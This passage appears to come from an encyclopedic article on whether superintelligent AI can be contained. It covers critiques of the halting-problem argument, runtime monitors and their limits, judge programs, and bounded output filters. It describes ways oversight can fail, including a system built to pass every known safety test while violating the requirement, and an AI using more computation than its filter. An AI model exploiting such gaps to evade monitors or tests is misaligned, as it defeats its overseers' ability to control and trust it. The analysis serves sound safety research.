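The main published criticism is *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. It argues that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, whereas engineers want to know about particular ones. No method can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Similarly, anyone can predict what a program will do if it only prints "I am not dangerous" and stops.

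Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They accept that formal verification works for restricted programs, such as train schedulers, but argue that a machine able to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change would need a general programming language and the state of the world as its input, which existing verification methods cannot handle. CSER answers that engineers could build even a very capable AI not to run arbitrary subroutines. People can work through any program with pencil and paper, but that ability does not make them unpredictable in principle, because they choose what to work on for reasons. Alfonseca and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply.

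The critics could have gone further, because a machine that can run any program may still have provable limits. For example, the proof about seL4's storage channels holds whatever programs run on it. The theorem does apply to a single machine that runs any program it receives and then harms people if the program halts. No procedure could predict the result for every input. But guards who knew how the machine worked would have enough reason to keep it locked up without such predictions.

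Yampolskiy doubts that people can fully control advanced AI, but in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) he describes a fixed program that plays noughts and crosses as fully verifiable and controllable. He concentrates on superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself because he considers it the worst case. The disagreement is therefore about whether a superintelligence could be restricted enough to verify and still be useful, which the halting problem does not settle.

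### Tests that refuse too much, and machines with limits

The definition of containment also requires guards to allow every harmless program to run. Without that requirement, a simple test would work even in Alfonseca and colleagues' model. Guards could refuse any program that contains the HarmHumans instruction. They would wrongly refuse HaltHarm when *T* never halts, but they would never let a harmful program through.

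Guards can deal with slow tests in a similar way. In the Max Planck Society's announcement of the result, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, warns that people would not know whether the containment algorithm was still analysing a threat or had stopped to contain the AI, and concludes that this makes the algorithm unusable. But guards could set a deadline of a week and refuse anything the test had not cleared by then. They would refuse some harmless programs, and perhaps every program capable enough to be interesting. How many harmless programs they would refuse is a practical question.

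A limit on running time removes the halting problem. If the computer stops every program after a million steps, guards can find out whether *T* finishes by running it that long. Limited memory also makes the problem decidable in principle, because a computer with finite memory has a finite number of possible states. But there may be far too many to check, since a million bits of memory have 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ states. Melo and colleagues suggest designing for a range closer to 2⁸⁰. Checking that many would still take about 38 million years at a billion checks per second, or 38 years on a million such computers.

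The busy beaver problem, which Alfonseca and colleagues use as an illustration, gives an idea of how this works in practice. The task is to find which of Turing's simple abstract machines, with a given number of internal states, writes the most symbols before halting. The general problem is undecidable. In 2021 Alfonseca and colleagues reported that about 40 five-state machines were still unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the five-state case, which covers nearly 17 trillion possible machines. People can therefore solve an undecidable problem up to a given size, but they need ever more complicated methods as the size grows, and any AI worth confining has vastly more than five states.

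Guards might also accept occasional mistakes. Alfonseca and colleagues concede that approximate methods could make the error rate arbitrarily small, though never zero. *The Alignment Trap* (2025), which argues that aligning AI is impossible, states that under general conditions such impossibility results hold even if people allow a small error. The two claims may refer to different kinds of error. A method can be wrong about only a tiny share of all programs and still fail completely on some of them, and the laboratory's AI could be one of those. An error rate averaged over all possible programs is therefore almost no guide to how the method will perform on a particular machine.

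### Prediction and enforcement

Lampson treated confinement as a constraint on a running program. The theorem does not apply to this kind of protection, because it does not require predicting what the program will do. A supervisor could run HaltHarm without determining whether *T* halts, and refuse the request if the program ever tried to carry out HarmHumans.

Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider (2006), in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, compare the two approaches formally. A check that accepts or rejects every program before it runs can enforce only decidable properties. Their example is a rule against writing to the boot sector, the part of a disk that a computer reads when it starts up, which they represent as memory cells 0 to 511. No procedure can decide for every program whether it will ever write there, by the same argument as for HaltHarm. But a monitor that watches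 the program run only has to check each write before it happens and block it if the cell number is below 512.

Monitors also have limits, which *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider 2000) had worked out earlier. A monitor can enforce a rule only if any violation becomes apparent at a definite point in a single run. For example, it can enforce a ban on sending messages after reading a file, and needs to remember only whether the program has read one. A ban on leaking information fails this test, because whether a message leaks a secret depends partly on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different. A monitor can prevent such leaks only by enforcing a stricter rule, such as the ban on all messages after reading a file, which also blocks harmless ones. Lampson's masking also restricts harmless behavior, since the supervisor fixes a program's effect on the machine even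 when letting it vary would have done no harm.

Hamlen and colleagues note that a monitor can also fail because it cannot observe the events that matter. This problem is more serious for AI, because no real computer has a HarmHumans instruction for a supervisor to refuse, and displaying a harmful answer may take the same operations as displaying a helpful one.

### Later results on checking AI

Melo and colleagues accept that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, meaning that its outputs always satisfy a given standard. They propose instead to build AI from components and operations with proven properties, and to force it to halt. A "judge" program then checks each output and substitutes a harmless default for any that fail. The final output always passes the check, though people lose some useful answers. The guarantee can fail if developers run the model in a loop,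 as they do with AI agents, because outputs that pass individually may not pass as a sequence. Melo and colleagues therefore want a limit on the whole system's running time.

Gumbau Mezquita replies that this moves the difficulty elsewhere. Exhaustive search can in principle check one fixed, finite system, but it may take impossibly long, as it would for chess, which has around 10⁴⁴ positions. No procedure can certify safety across all possible finite machines, or decide in general whether a safe system will still be safe after it next modifies itself. He argues that using another AI as a supervisor does not help, because a supervisor able to fully audit a general AI would itself need auditing.

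These results count against plans to certify an AI once and then let it rewrite itself without confinement. They count much less against confining it, because Lampson's supervisor does not have to understand the program it restrains. The seL4 proof, for example, still applies if a program rewrites itself, provided the kernel stays unchanged. Gumbau Mezquita classes confinement as a tradeoff that gives up some of what the AI could do, which is a weaker claim than that confinement cannot work.

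He also proves that for any fixed schedule of finite tests, someone could build a changing system that passes every test yet violates the safety requirement at every stage. This is a fair warning to gatekeepers who rely on test results. Building such a system requires knowing the tests beforehand, so secret or random tests would make it harder, but they would not provide certainty either.

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) uses the halting problem to argue that perfect alignment and full control are unattainable. It recommends a varied population of AI agents that keep one another in check. In its experiments, language models held ten ethical debates in two configurations, and openly available models changed their opinions more often than proprietary ones. These experiments provide evidence about how models influence one another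 in conversation, but they do not test whether an AI can be confined.

### When people have to judge the answer

The theorem assumes that harm is a yes-or-no matter and shows that a computer cannot always predict it. A gatekeeper has a different problem, which is to work out what will happen if people act on a finite answer the AI has already given. If the answer is a new drug, even a machine that could solve the halting problem would need an accurate model of the patients before it could help. It would also need a definition of harm, and Melo and colleagues call defining the judge the main practical difficulty with their own proposal.

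The theorem is more relevant when the answer is a program. If a confined AI writes software to run a power grid, the reviewers have no general method for correctly sorting all such software into safe and unsafe. They can ask the AI to supply a proof of safety with the software, which is called proof-carrying code, and reject anything without a valid proof. They would reject some safe software, and a valid proof would establish only that the software met their definition of safety.

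An automatic filter also usually has to judge an answer within seconds. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) studies the structural limits of filters with limited computing power, like those that screen the prompts and outputs of current language models. A superintelligence might use far more computation to compose an answer than the filter could use to check it. Unlike undecidability, this disadvantage depends on how the operators divide the computing power, and they could reduce it by giving the filter more time or the AI less.
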